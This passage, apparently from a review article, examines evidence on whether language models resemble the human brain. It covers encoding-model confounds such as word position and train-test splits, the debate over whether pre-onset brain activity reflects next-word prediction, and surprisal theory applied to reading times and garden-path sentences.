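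A further objection is that the choice of voxels may favour simple features. Schrimpf's team, and later Hadidi's, kept only the voxels that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. This selects voxels that are active whenever someone reads a sentence, but an encoding model needs voxels whose activity varies from one sentence to the next. If the chosen voxels respond about equally to every sentence, simple features such as position might predict their activity unusually well.

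Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published version. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and list the choice of voxels as a limitation. They also concede that a large model is at a disadvantage against a handful of simple features, because it has thousands of weights to fit to a few hundred noisy measurements. This would make the overlap look larger than it is. They reviewed 28 encoding studies on other recordings and found one that had used shuffled splits.

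Fewer studies have controlled for position than for word rate. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth noticed in 2023 that the fMRI signal depends on position during the first 100 seconds of a story, and removed that part from their tests. Hadidi and colleagues saw a similar effect in their data and think it may occur in other recordings of people listening to stories.

The problem with shuffled splits is therefore established for the three datasets and for the studies that used shuffled splits on them. The 80 to 90% overlap is a less general finding. It shows that we cannot use these recordings to distinguish a language model from a much simpler description of the text, but longer and more varied recordings might make that possible.

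### Word meaning and sentence structure

If static embeddings account for most of the match, word order and grammar should matter little. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Pereira recordings, in which people had read normal sentences, by giving GPT-2 XL damaged versions of the same sentences. One of the originals is "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen."

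The team changed the word order by swapping neighbouring words between one and seven times, reversing the whole sentence, or scrambling it so that words that usually go together ended up far apart. In other conditions they kept only the content words, only the nouns (which leaves little more than "beekeeper's interest plants pollen"), or only function words such as "in", "every" and "that". They also replaced the sentence with a paraphrase, another sentence from the same passage, a sentence on the same topic from a different passage, or an unrelated sentence. As a control, they used a list of random words as long as the original sentence.

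Kauf and colleagues found that the brain score depended mainly on word meanings, carried largely by content words, and much less on word order and function words. They connect this to the idea that the human language system exists to extract meaning from strings of words. On that reading, the match reflects something real about the brain. The model and the brain would represent similar information, but they wouldn't have to work out sentence structure in the same way.

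There are two problems with using this study as evidence. The first is that Kauf's team used shuffled splits, though Hadidi and colleagues credit them as the only one of the eight affected teams to have said so clearly. The second is that content words reveal which passage a sentence comes from. A test sentence about beekeepers will have embeddings close to those of the other beekeeping sentences in the fitting set, even if its words are in the wrong order, so the regression can predict the activity shared across the passage. Deleting the content words, which lowered the score most, would also have hidden which passage the sentence came from.

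The other problem is that length and position are correlated with the other features of these passages. In Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis, position and word rate accounted for around 55% of what GloVe explained and more than 80% of what a representation of grammatical structure explained. They concluded that the Pereira data are not well suited to separating the contributions of word meaning and grammar. Still, their results with contiguous splits are similar to Kauf's. Single-word meanings explain a lot beyond length and position, and adding structure explains little more.

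Ni Yang, Rui He and colleagues studied the same question with more people and more natural material in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used existing fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. The recordings came in nine runs, and the team always tested on a complete run that they had left out of the fitting. In all three languages, FastText, a static embedding method, predicted the recordings at least as well as a multilingual version of BERT.

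That comparison has a weakness, because FastText and BERT also differ in design, training text and vocabulary. Yang's team therefore compared two layers of BERT on the English recordings: the input layer, where a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and the last layer, where its embedding reflects the whole sentence. In 46 of 416 brain regions, the last layer predicted activity that the input layer did not. The input layer added nothing to the last layer's predictions in any region. So context helped, but the 46 regions did not form a consistent pattern in the areas expected to process context.

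Two features of the design may have limited how well the contextual model matched the brain data. The team gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas listeners had heard the whole story up to that point. *The Little Prince* also has fairly simple sentences and a straightforward plot, so single words may already convey most of a sentence's meaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that context might matter more in texts with more ambiguity or with links across long distances.

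Together, the three studies support one version of the view that models match brain data by capturing regularities in text. In this version, the brain and the model both respond to which words are present, and the model's embeddings represent those words well. A better train-test split cannot remove this effect. Hadidi's team still found that contextual models outperformed static ones on all three of their datasets, so the evidence does not show that context is irrelevant. How much it adds seems to depend on the recordings and on how much context the researchers give the model.

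### Sounds that the model never heard

Oota and colleagues found a match between text-only models and early auditory cortex, which Toneva attributes to word length. The same match appears in the recordings of *The Little Prince*. Yang's team used only models trained on written text, yet brain scores were highest in the primary auditory cortex.

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) found a similar effect inside the embeddings. They identified the parts of an embedding that are useful for predicting brain activity, then tried to recover various properties of the speech from those parts alone. The speaker's loudness was easier to recover from them than from an equally small part of the embedding chosen without brain data.

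The model had received only a transcript, so it had no information about loudness. Paris and Finn think that the brain-predictive part preserves language features that tend to correlate with loudness, and that these features help the regression because listeners' brains respond to sound. In natural speech, meaning, grammar, word position and the way a word is spoken all vary together, so a good prediction does not show which of them the brain was responding to.

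The same correlations are present in recordings from language areas. Oota's team still found a match there after removing low-level features. This is good evidence that word length isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether word meaning is.

### What remains after the controls

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, altered pretrained models and compared the brain scores of the altered versions to separate different sources of improvement. They concluded that better next-word prediction and information about single words could not account for all of the improvement. Unlike the overlap measure, this test examines the effect of changing the model, so researchers do not have to decide in advance which simple features to credit for the variance they share with the model.

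*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared ordinary language models with three transformers trained on protein sequences. Like BERT, these three learned by filling in missing items. Parra fitted both kinds of model to brain data from six people in the 243-sentence part of the Pereira dataset. As a share of the noise ceiling, brain scores were at least 0.23 for the language models and at most 0.03 for the protein models.

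The protein model's poor match to brain data rules out one sceptical possibility, that any large trained transformer would do well because the regression has so many features to choose from. It is less useful for choosing between the two explanations in this debate, because both predict that a protein model will do poorly. A model trained on proteins has not learned which English words go together, so it lacks the regularities that would produce the match if the regularity-capture explanation were right.

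Parra also found that brain scores dropped by as much as 0.4 when he removed the signals that mark each token's position. He takes this as a sign that structural information matters to the match. Given the Los Angeles group's results, the drop could also mean that position was a confound that helped predict the recordings. A model that has learned to rely on position signals will generally work badly without them, so the drop may also just reflect a model that works worse overall. Parra does not report whether his test sets consisted of whole passages, which matters a great deal for this dataset.

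The strongest case that a few simple features can explain the match comes from Chandan Singh, Richard Antonello and colleagues. They used AI to answer yes-or-no questions about each stretch of ten words in a set of stories, such as whether the passage describes a physical sensation. They then narrowed the list to 35 questions and used the answers as features in an encoding model. According to Nastase's *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues* (2026), the 35 answers predicted brain activity in fMRI about as well as language-model embeddings with more than a thousand dimensions.

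If this holds, most of the information that language models share with fMRI data may be about the topics and events a text describes. But the 35 questions are not simple features like sentence length, because answering them requires understanding the text. The result is evidence against the idea that a high fMRI score reveals the particular steps a language model uses to process a sentence, though it does not suggest that the brain's response is shallow.

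Nastase thinks the result is sound but doubts it shows that the 35 questions outperform language models. The team gave the language models only ten words of context, to match the questions. They also compressed each person's roughly 100,000 voxels into 100 summary signals before fitting, which may suit a model with few features. The comparison varied from person to person, and the language model Llama was clearly ahead in one of them. In ECoG, the 35 questions were among the weakest predictors, while the language models did well. To test whether the questions themselves matter, he suggested using the same procedure to pick the 35 best features of a language model's embedding and checking whether they do equally well.

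Paris and Finn's work comes close to such a control, though with a different method and purpose. They wanted to know how many dimensions of an embedding are needed to predict brain responses. They first fitted an ordinary ridge regression, which gives a table of predicted responses, XW, with one column per voxel or electrode. The predicted responses of different voxels tend to rise and fall together, so a few shared patterns can describe most of the table. Paris and Finn took the k most important patterns, found the k directions in the embedding that produce them, and discarded the rest of the embedding. They then fitted a new regression on those k directions, and increased k until prediction on held-out recordings stopped improving.

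Paris and Finn did this with three sets of recordings, two from electrodes inside the brain and one from fMRI, and always tested on held-out stretches or stories. Between 1% and 3% of the original dimensions were enough to match the score from the full embeddings. For the podcast that Goldstein's and Hong's teams had also used, the average was 20 dimensions. When Paris and Finn instead kept the directions along which the embeddings vary most, chosen without using the brain data, they generally needed hundreds. The directions that matter most for describing words inside a language model are therefore different from those that matter most for predicting the brain.

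The small set of directions that Paris and Finn found in one group of listeners also worked for a listener they had left out, after they fitted new weights for that person. The fit is therefore unlikely to exploit noise in individual recordings, but it could still depend on regularities in the texts, since the listeners within each dataset heard the same words. The directions carried over only partly between datasets, and part of the loss seems to come from differences between the texts. In all three datasets, a word's position in its sentence was among the properties that were easier to read from the brain-predictive directions.

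Paris and Finn leave open why so few dimensions suffice. Human brain recordings may be so coarse that about twenty dimensions capture everything they can show about language. Or the embeddings may lack much of what the brain represents, so only a few of their dimensions help the regression.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict brain activity badly and compared them with closely matched models that predicted it well. The models with the poor brain match did substantially worse on language tasks. A model therefore needs the information that links it to the brain in order to do well on language tasks. That information could be knowledge of what words mean, a way of combining words that people and models share, or both.

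## Do brain recordings show that people predict the next word as models do?

Many neuroscientists think that listeners, like GPT-2, predict the next word. According to predictive coding, a theory that began in research on vision, the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects its errors. If people process words this way, the brain and the model have prediction in common, as well as information about which words a text contains. Schrimpf's team argued that the brain does predict words because, across 43 models, those that predicted the next word more accurately also tended to have higher brain scores. Goldstein and colleagues looked for predictions in the brain signals that came before each word. Other researchers have since proposed explanations for both findings that don't require the brain to predict words.

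### Why good predictors might match the brain

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared 97 representations from 14 language systems, many of them different layers of the same network. The systems included static embeddings, left-to-right models such as GPT-2, BERT-style models, two translation models, and networks that label words, for instance by part of speech. The brain data came from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. Representations that held more information about the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.847.

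Antonello and Huth then checked whether other properties of a representation also went with high brain scores, including how useful it is in general. For each representation, such as a layer of BERT, they trained a small network to compress a text's GloVe embeddings into the 20 numbers that best helped to reconstruct it. A representation got a high generality score if its 20 numbers also worked well for reconstructing the other representations. They also gave each representation a translation score, which measured how well its 20 numbers could reconstruct a layer of an English-to-German translation model.

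The next-word prediction and translation scores both correlated strongly with brain scores, and GPT-2's layers ranked highest on every measure. The correlation with translation doesn't show that listeners silently translate podcasts into German, and Antonello and Huth think the correlation with next-word prediction is equally weak evidence that listeners predict. They propose feature discovery as an alternative explanation. To predict words well, a network has to pick up many properties of language, such as parts of speech, the topic, and which person a pronoun refers to. Networks trained on other tasks learn some of the same properties. An encoding model can use these properties to predict brain activity, however the brain came to represent them.

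They also compared the layers of GPT-2 and found that the last layers explained less of the fMRI signal than the middle layers in nearly every voxel. The last layers are the most useful for predicting the next word, because the model computes its prediction from the final one. They should therefore match the brain best if the brain matches GPT-2 because both predict.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. A brain that predicted words would also have to keep track of the words it had already heard, and GPT-2's middle layers may represent those words better than its last layers do. The 97 representations come from only 14 systems and are not independent cases, so the data cannot show that general usefulness causes the match either. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain may well use predictive coding, but they argue that the correlation across models would look much the same if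 the brain did not.

### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein's team first measured how well people predict the next word. Fifty people went through the podcast's transcript with only ten words visible at a time, typed a guess at the next word, and then saw the right answer. On average they guessed 28% of the 5,113 words correctly, whereas always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. The words people found easy to guess were mostly those to which GPT-2 gave high probabilities, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation fell to 0.46 when GPT-2's input was limited to the two preceding tokens.

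People can therefore predict many words when asked to, but the nine ECoG patients were not asked to predict and simply listened. Goldstein's team used each word's embedding to predict the brain signal at a range of times, including before the word began. Successful prediction of the signal before the word began is called pre-onset encoding. Since the patients had not yet heard the word, the team took this as a sign that the brain was already representing it.

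With GloVe embeddings, the regression predicted brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds, or about two words, before the speaker said the word. At these early times, it was more accurate for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly. With GPT-2's own embeddings, it predicted brain activity up to four seconds, or about eleven words, before the word. Listeners could hardly have known a particular word that far ahead, but a contextual embedding also carries information about the words before it, so it should help to predict the brain's responses to those words too. GloVe embeddings lack that information, so the analyses that use them matter more for the claim about prediction.

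Goldstein's team also looked at words GPT-2 had guessed wrong. Before such a word began, the team could predict brain activity from the embedding of GPT-2's wrong guess. After it began, activity matched the word the speaker said. The team concluded that activity before the word reflects what listeners expect, even when they are mistaken.

Neighbouring words are related, which might produce the effect, so the researchers ran several controls. They removed from each GloVe embedding the information it shared with the previous word's embedding. They also replaced GloVe with arbitrary embeddings, which are lists of random numbers that identify each word but carry no other information about it. With these, they repeated the analysis after removing word pairs that occurred more than once. In every control, the embeddings still predicted the brain signal before the word began. In another test, the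 arbitrary embeddings of the previous and upcoming words together predicted the signal better than the previous word's embedding alone.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, found that adding the embeddings of seven upcoming words to GPT-2's embedding of the current word raised brain scores by 23% on average in fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. The gain was largest when the last of the seven words was eight words ahead, or about three seconds of speech. The best distance was longer for areas in the frontal lobe than for areas in the temporal lobe. Random embeddings gave no gain. Words that GPT-2 had generated as a continuation gave a similar but smaller gain, which listeners' responses to those words can't explain because they never heard them. But GPT-2 generated the words from the story so far, so their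 embeddings may have improved the description of what listeners had already heard.

### How an upcoming word can predict an earlier response

Pre-onset encoding can appear even if the brain never predicts anything. Suppose someone hears "pine tree", and their brain responds to each word only as it arrives. In ordinary text, words like "tree" tend to follow words like "pine", so the embedding of "tree" holds some information about the word before it. The regression can use that information to predict the response to "pine", which happens before "tree" begins.

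The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a feature of one word has a correlation of 0.3 with the same feature of the next word, and a correlation of 0.15 with the brain's response to its own word. If the next word is related to the earlier response only through the earlier word, its correlation with that response is the product of the two:

0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045

This correlation of 0.045 is less than a third of the direct correlation, but it can be detected in a long recording. If the podcast's 5,113 words were independent, the standard error would be about 0.014, so 0.045 would be about three standard errors above zero. With 85,000 independent words, it would be about thirteen standard errors above zero.

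The same arithmetic can make predictable words appear more strongly encoded before they arrive. A word is usually predictable because it is closely related to the words before it. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring features is 0.4 for predictable words and 0.2 for unpredictable ones. The correlations with the earlier response are then 0.06 and 0.03, although the brain in this example doesn't represent either kind of word until it arrives.

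If the brain did predict the next word, the correlation would be higher than 0.045. But researchers could recognise the excess only if they knew every relation between neighbouring words that the regression could use, and in real recordings they do not.

### Testing signals that cannot predict

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) got round this by running the same analysis on "passive control systems", signals that carry the same words and all the relations between them but cannot predict. If the supposed signs of prediction appear in these signals too, the relations between words are enough to produce them.

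They first repeated the brain analysis on two public sets of MEG recordings. In one, three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, containing 85,719 words. In the other, 27 people had each listened to about an hour of computer-generated speech, which varied in speed and had gaps between sentences. It consisted of four stories with a total of 7,745 words. For each word, the team used GPT-2 embeddings, GloVe embeddings or arbitrary vectors to predict brain activity from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it.

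Pre-onset encoding appeared in both datasets with all three kinds of embedding. GPT-2 did best and the arbitrary vectors worst, though even those did surprisingly well. In the Sherlock Holmes recordings, all three listeners showed higher correlations for the words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as most likely than for the other words. The differences were small (0.004, 0.006 and 0.011), although they amounted to improvements of 17%, 25% and 46%. The team did not reliably find this advantage in the recordings of 27 people.

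The first control system replaced the MEG signal with word vectors, so while "my" was being spoken, the signal was the vector for "my". Each word's vector was then used to predict the vectors before it. This worked for both GloVe and the arbitrary vectors, and earlier GloVe vectors were easier to predict when the later word was predictable. GPT-2's embeddings gave the same result, but they are not a proper control because GPT-2 itself predicts the next word.

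However, a brain encoding analysis maps embeddings onto a different kind of signal, so the team used the speech itself as a second control. For each word, they measured the average energy in eight frequency bands and the overall loudness, then predicted these nine numbers from the embedding of a later word. A sound recording does not predict what the speaker will say next, but its acoustic features could also be predicted from later words. The team ran this analysis on Goldstein's podcast as well, and the table compares the results with those from the brain recordings.

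| Material | Brain activity predictable before the word | Stronger for predictable words | Sound predictable before the word | Stronger for predictable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock Holmes, 3 listeners (MEG) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Four computer-generated stories, 27 listeners (MEG) | yes | not reliably | yes | no |
| Podcast, 9 patients (ECoG, from Goldstein and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

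In the podcast, 52% of the words just before predictable words were content words, compared with 45% of the words just before unpredictable ones. Content words tend to be longer and more varied in sound, so this difference alone might have produced the advantage. Schönmann's team therefore drew 100 smaller random samples with matching proportions of each type of word, and still found the advantage.

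They consider the second row good evidence for their explanation, because where the speech showed no advantage for predictable words, the brain recordings showed none either. But other differences between the datasets could have had this effect. The 27 listeners each heard less than a tenth as many words as the three Sherlock Holmes listeners. The team also did not know when each word in these stories ended, so their sound measurements were cruder because they included the silences between words.

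### Why the earlier controls do not help

Goldstein's team had argued that if pre-onset encoding survived the removal of repeated word pairs, related words could not be the cause. They reasoned that arbitrary vectors contain only a word's identity, so the regression could learn from them only which particular words came before that word, and would have nothing to learn if each pair occurred once. Schönmann and colleagues removed repeated pairs from all three texts, which cut the Sherlock Holmes material to 43,670 words. The arbitrary vectors still predicted the earlier sound better than chance.

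Removing repeated word pairs leaves looser relations between words in place. The procedure keeps one copy each of "the dog", "a dog" and "his dog" because they are different pairs, but in all three the word before "dog" is short and usually unstressed. The regression can therefore learn an association between "dog" and a short, quiet word before it, which may be enough to predict something about the earlier sound or the brain's response to it.

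The more thorough correction, residualisation, uses a regression to predict each word's embedding from the previous word's, and keeps only the part that the regression cannot predict. In "You know my methods", the team removed from the embedding of "know" whatever the embedding of "You" could predict, and did the same for "my" and "methods". Afterwards, the later embeddings could no longer predict the earlier ones. But the corrected embeddings could still predict the earlier sound, and in the Sherlock Holmes stories and the podcast the advantage for predictable words remained.

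Residualisation removes only what the embedding captures about the previous word, but the brain may also respond to properties that the embedding describes poorly, such as how loudly the speaker said the word. In the illustrative example, if the response to "pine" depended only on the feature in the embedding, subtracting that feature's contribution from "tree" would reduce the correlation of 0.045 to zero. But suppose the loudness of "pine" has a correlation of 0.15 with the response, and the corrected embedding of "tree" still has a correlation of 0.2 with that loudness. The next word would then correlate with the earlier response at 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

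Schönmann and colleagues therefore propose that pre-onset encoding should count as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in a passive control system. It was not stronger in their recordings, but the test is demanding and we can conclude little from this failure. Measurements of sound contain almost no noise and MEG recordings contain a great deal, so sound can give higher correlations than the brain even if the brain does predict. The team hopes that brain activity might pass the test in less noisy recordings, such as ECoG. They also suggest selecting stretches of speech in which the relations between words don't allow the later word to predict the earlier sound.

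The argument also applies to decoding, in which researchers try to identify a word from brain activity. Goldstein's team had trained a neural network that identified words better than chance about a second before they began. If the activity before a word reflects earlier words, and those words are related to the next one, a decoder can use that relation to identify the next word. A more flexible decoder may find subtler relations.

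The analysis of GPT-2's wrong guesses is harder to interpret, because Schönmann's team did not report running it on their control systems. In principle it has the same weakness. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guess will usually be closely related to them, often more closely than the surprising word the speaker said next. The guess's embedding could then predict the response to those earlier words better than the actual word's embedding could. Running the analysis on the podcast's audio would show whether this happens.

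One reviewer at *eLife*, which published the paper, questioned whether the distinction mattered, since people are statistical learners and picking up on the relations between words might be what prediction is. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a spectrogram also contains those relations, and no one would say that it predicts. The difference is between representing words that have already arrived and generating an expectation about the next one. Another reviewer noted that the study leaves open whether prediction contributes to pre-onset encoding alongside the relations between words. The team agreed and said that they had set out to test a method, and that whether brains predict was a separate question.

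In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the paper, Antonello (2026) calls the explanation based on relations between words the "mirage" pathway. He recommends adding experiments that intervene on the brain or the stimulus, since encoding results are correlational. The same problem arises outside language. In an earlier MEG experiment, researchers reported decoding the tone people expected before they heard it. A reanalysis, *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation during the prediction of an upcoming stimulus* (2025), traced the result to the tone sequences. The most likely next tone was also close in pitch to the one before, so a decoder that picked up the previous tone would appear to have decoded the next one.

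### Does the brain activate the next word early?

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, asked what brain activity before a word contains. They used the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the same podcast data from nine patients, and they too found pre-onset encoding, up to a second before the word. It persisted after they removed the influence of the previous eight words from each embedding, and it shrank only slightly when they removed repeated pairs.

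They took this persistence to mean that similarity between neighbouring embeddings could not explain the effect. That is correct for the embeddings, but the sound recordings in Schönmann's study passed similar controls. Azizpour's team acknowledged that they could not remove every regularity in natural speech, so they put more weight on two further tests.

An ordinary encoding analysis fits new weights at every moment, so the weights that predict brain activity half a second before a word may have nothing in common with those that predict it afterwards. If the brain activates its representation of "tree" before the word begins, weights fitted after it begins should also work beforehand. Azizpour's team took the weights from about 300 milliseconds after the word began, when encoding was strongest, and applied them to earlier moments. These weights worked only shortly before the word, and could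 account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the encoding before it began.

The team then took the activity before each word and removed everything they could predict from the activity after it. This should also remove any early copy of the word's later representation. The procedure necessarily eliminated the brief overlap, but most of the pre-onset encoding remained, so an early copy of the word was not the main source of that encoding.

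Their other test followed Caucheteux, Gramfort and King in adding the embeddings of upcoming words to that of the current word. In MEG and ECoG, adding the next word did not improve the prediction of brain activity until the listener heard that word. Adding earlier words did improve it, even after the current word had begun. The result was the same with GloVe embeddings, which is important because GPT-2's embedding of the current word already contains some information about the next one, leaving the next word's embedding with less to add.

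Azizpour's team think the fMRI result may arise because fMRI is slow. Caucheteux and colleagues had also averaged the embeddings within each 1.5-second scan. Upcoming words might then improve the description of the general topic, even if the brain doesn't represent any specific word in advance.

The result is harder to reconcile with Goldstein's finding, from some of the same ECoG recordings, that the upcoming word added information beyond the previous word. One possible reason is that Goldstein's team used arbitrary vectors for that test. A short list of random numbers describes the previous word poorly, so the next word's vector could have helped by filling in information about the previous one. GloVe and GPT-2 embeddings describe the previous word much better.

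*eLife* published *Reassessing prediction in the brain* with its reviews, and the editors rated the evidence for its main conclusions as incomplete. One reviewer pointed out that the brain's prediction of a word need not resemble its response to that word. The brain might represent an expectation in a compressed form, or as probabilities spread over many words, and convert it when the word arrives. Weights fitted to brain activity after the word would then fail on activity before it, even though the brain was predicting. Azizpour and colleagues accepted in their reply that this test rules out only one kind of prediction, where the brain activates in advance the pattern that the word will later evoke. They argued that adding upcoming words to the regression is a broader test, because it would detect an expectation in any format that a weighted sum of features can capture.

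That reply is strong only if the embeddings resemble the listener's expectation. A listener torn between "tree" and "cone" may represent something between the two, or only that a noun is coming, and the embedding of the word the speaker then says would match that only loosely. Another reviewer objected that the team had excluded words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, had given GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, and had largely left out significance tests. The excluded words tend to be longer and rarer, and the brain may treat them differently. The team promised to rerun the analyses with those words and with longer contexts.

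The same reviewer doubted the conclusion that earlier words stay active in the brain. Listeners often recognise a word only as it ends, when the next one is beginning, so we would expect some response to the earlier word at that point. Azizpour's team replied that the word two positions back also improved the prediction, a result that delayed recognition may not explain.

### Evidence from the response after a word

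None of these critics denies that the brain predicts. Schönmann and colleagues write that a large body of work suggests human language processing is inherently predictive. Most of that work measures responses after a word arrives. If listeners have expectations, an unexpected word should produce a different response from an expected one, and it does.

The podcast recordings show this effect too. Goldstein's team found that activity about 400 milliseconds after a word rose with GPT-2's surprisal for it. They also measured GPT-2's uncertainty before each word, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates and low when it puts most of it on a few. Activity before a word began was higher when this uncertainty was lower. Because surprisal and uncertainty are related, the team controlled for each when testing the other.

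*Neural recordings of continuous speech reveal robust signatures of prediction* (2025) extends such findings to people listening to a language they learned later. In native speakers and two groups of learners, surprisal and measures of uncertainty about the coming speech sounds each helped to predict brain responses, whether the expectations were based on the sounds within a word, on whole words or on the sentence. The researchers compared the full model with versions that each left out one measure, to find what that measure explained beyond the others.

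Responses to a word the listener has already heard are less exposed to the confound in pre-onset encoding, but they are only indirect evidence of prediction. An unexpected word may produce a larger response because the brain had predicted another one, or because the new word is harder to fit into the sentence. Surprisal does not separate these possibilities, and the linguist John Hale originally proposed it in 2001 to measure how hard a word is to fit into the structure of a sentence. Brain activity that correlates with GPT-2's certainty before a word is also doubtful evidence, because that certainty depends on the words the listener has just heard, and the activity might be a response to those words.

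Controlled experiments can avoid some of these difficulties. Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen (2018), in *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*, wrote 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences. The two sentences in each pair led to the same final word, such as "baby", but with five exceptions they shared no other content words. In MEG recordings, the team found patterns of activity specific to the expected word. These patterns appeared about 100 milliseconds after the context had made that word clear, and soon faded.

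Because the sentences in a pair used different content words, exact word pairs can't explain the shared pattern. The two contexts may still have had a topic in common, since most sentences that lead to "baby" are about infants in some way. Later experiments of this type put a one-second pause before the expected word, and Azizpour's team are concerned that this may encourage people to guess deliberately. People would have less time to do that when listening to ordinary speech.

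### Prediction within phrases

If people do predict the next word, they may do it differently from language models. GPT-2 can use hundreds of preceding words for every prediction, but human working memory holds far less. Researchers from the Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, New York University and Zhejiang University tested whether people deal with this limit by organising their predictions around constituents. A constituent is a group of words that works as a unit in a sentence, such as "the old dog" in "the old dog slept by the door". Small constituents combine into larger ones.

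According to ESI (2026), the Frankfurt institute, the researchers expected predictions to be more accurate within a constituent than across its boundary. For example, a listener would predict "dog" from "the old" better than "slept" from "the old dog". Their experiments on brain activity and behaviour supported this. They concluded that the brain balances accuracy against the mental effort a prediction requires, rather than aiming for the most accurate prediction possible, and that the grammar of the sentence limits when and how much people predict.

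This conclusion is compatible with Goldstein's claim that listeners predict upcoming words, but it casts doubt on the claim that brains and language models share a principle of continuous next-word prediction. A model trained only to predict the next word gains nothing by using less of its context at the end of a phrase. Its predictions still tend to get worse there, because a new phrase can begin in many ways, so a drop in human accuracy at a boundary does not by itself show that people and models differ. The difference would be how much more human accuracy drops than the model's on the same words, because a limited memory would cause that extra drop.

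## Do models predict reading difficulty for the same reasons that people experience it?

Reading allows a stricter test of whether people and models predict words in the same way, because psycholinguists have a theory for converting a word's probability into a reading delay in milliseconds. If a language model's probabilities match readers' expectations, the delays calculated from them should be roughly right.

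### Surprisal theory

John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008) developed surprisal theory, under which the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal:

difficulty ∝ −log P(word | context)

Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit of surprisal and should add the same number of milliseconds of delay, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. A word with a probability of 0.01 (about 6.6 bits) should therefore cause about 6.6 times as much delay as a word with a probability of 0.5 (1 bit).

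Levy justified the logarithm by supposing that a reader assigns probabilities to many possible structures for the whole sentence. When a word arrives, the probabilities of structures that do not contain it drop to zero. The reader then divides the remaining probabilities by their earlier total, P(word | context), so that they add up to one again. The probability of every surviving structure therefore grows by the same factor, 1/P(word | context). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a set of beliefs has moved, is the average logarithm of this factor over the surviving structures. Because the factor is the same for all of them, the average is −log P(word | context), which is the surprisal.

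The individual structures cancel out of this result, so a language model with no explicit grammar can supply the probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that surprisal theory belongs to Marr's computational level, so even a perfect fit between surprisal and reading times would not show that people and models use the same algorithm.

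### Evidence from ordinary text

Psychologists used to estimate a word's probability by asking people to continue a sentence and counting how many gave that word. This "cloze" method works for likely words, but would need millions of people to tell a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001. Such small differences matter in surprisal theory, which predicts that raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 saves a reader as much time as raising it from 0.01 to 0.99, because both multiply the probability by 99.

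Language models can estimate very low word probabilities. In 2024, Shain and colleagues reported large-scale evidence that the effect of predictability on reading time is logarithmic. Yoshida's team cite that study as showing that model surprisal predicts reading better than cloze probability does. The logarithmic shape is still disputed, because Brothers and Kuperberg concluded in 2021 that the effect is linear in the probability itself. On a linear account, words with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 would be almost equally hard to read.

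Brain responses also fit the theory. In EEG recordings, the voltage dips about 400 milliseconds after a word, and this dip, the N400, is larger for less predictable words. Frank and colleagues linked such responses to surprisal in 2015.

Most of this evidence comes from newspaper articles and stories, which are a weak test. Long words and rare words take longer to read and also tend to have high surprisal. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) found that on ordinary sentences, adding surprisal to word length, frequency and position barely improved predictions of how reading times differ between words. Ordinary text also contains few difficult constructions, so a model could predict its reading times well and still be wrong about how people handle those constructions.

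### Garden-path sentences

The best-known example of a difficult construction is "The horse raced past the barn fell", from a 1970 paper by Thomas Bever. Readers take "raced" as the main verb and then can't fit "fell" into the sentence, which is grammatical and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads readers to a wrong interpretation first. They measure the difficulty by comparing the reading time for "fell" with the time for the same word in "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", where "that was" prevents the misreading.

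There are two main explanations of why readers slow down at "fell." In two-stage theories, readers keep only one or a few structures in mind and must rebuild the sentence when a word does not fit. This repair, called reanalysis, takes extra time. In surprisal theory, which has only one stage, readers slow down at "fell" because it is improbable, as they do at any other improbable word.

Suppose that by the word "barn" a reader gives a probability of 0.99 to the structure with "raced" as the main verb and 0.01 to the correct one. Suppose also that "fell" has a probability of 0.05 under the correct structure and is impossible under the other. The overall probability of "fell" is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which gives a surprisal of about 11 bits. In the control sentence only the correct structure is possible, so the surprisal is 4.3 bits. The garden path therefore adds about 6.6 bits.

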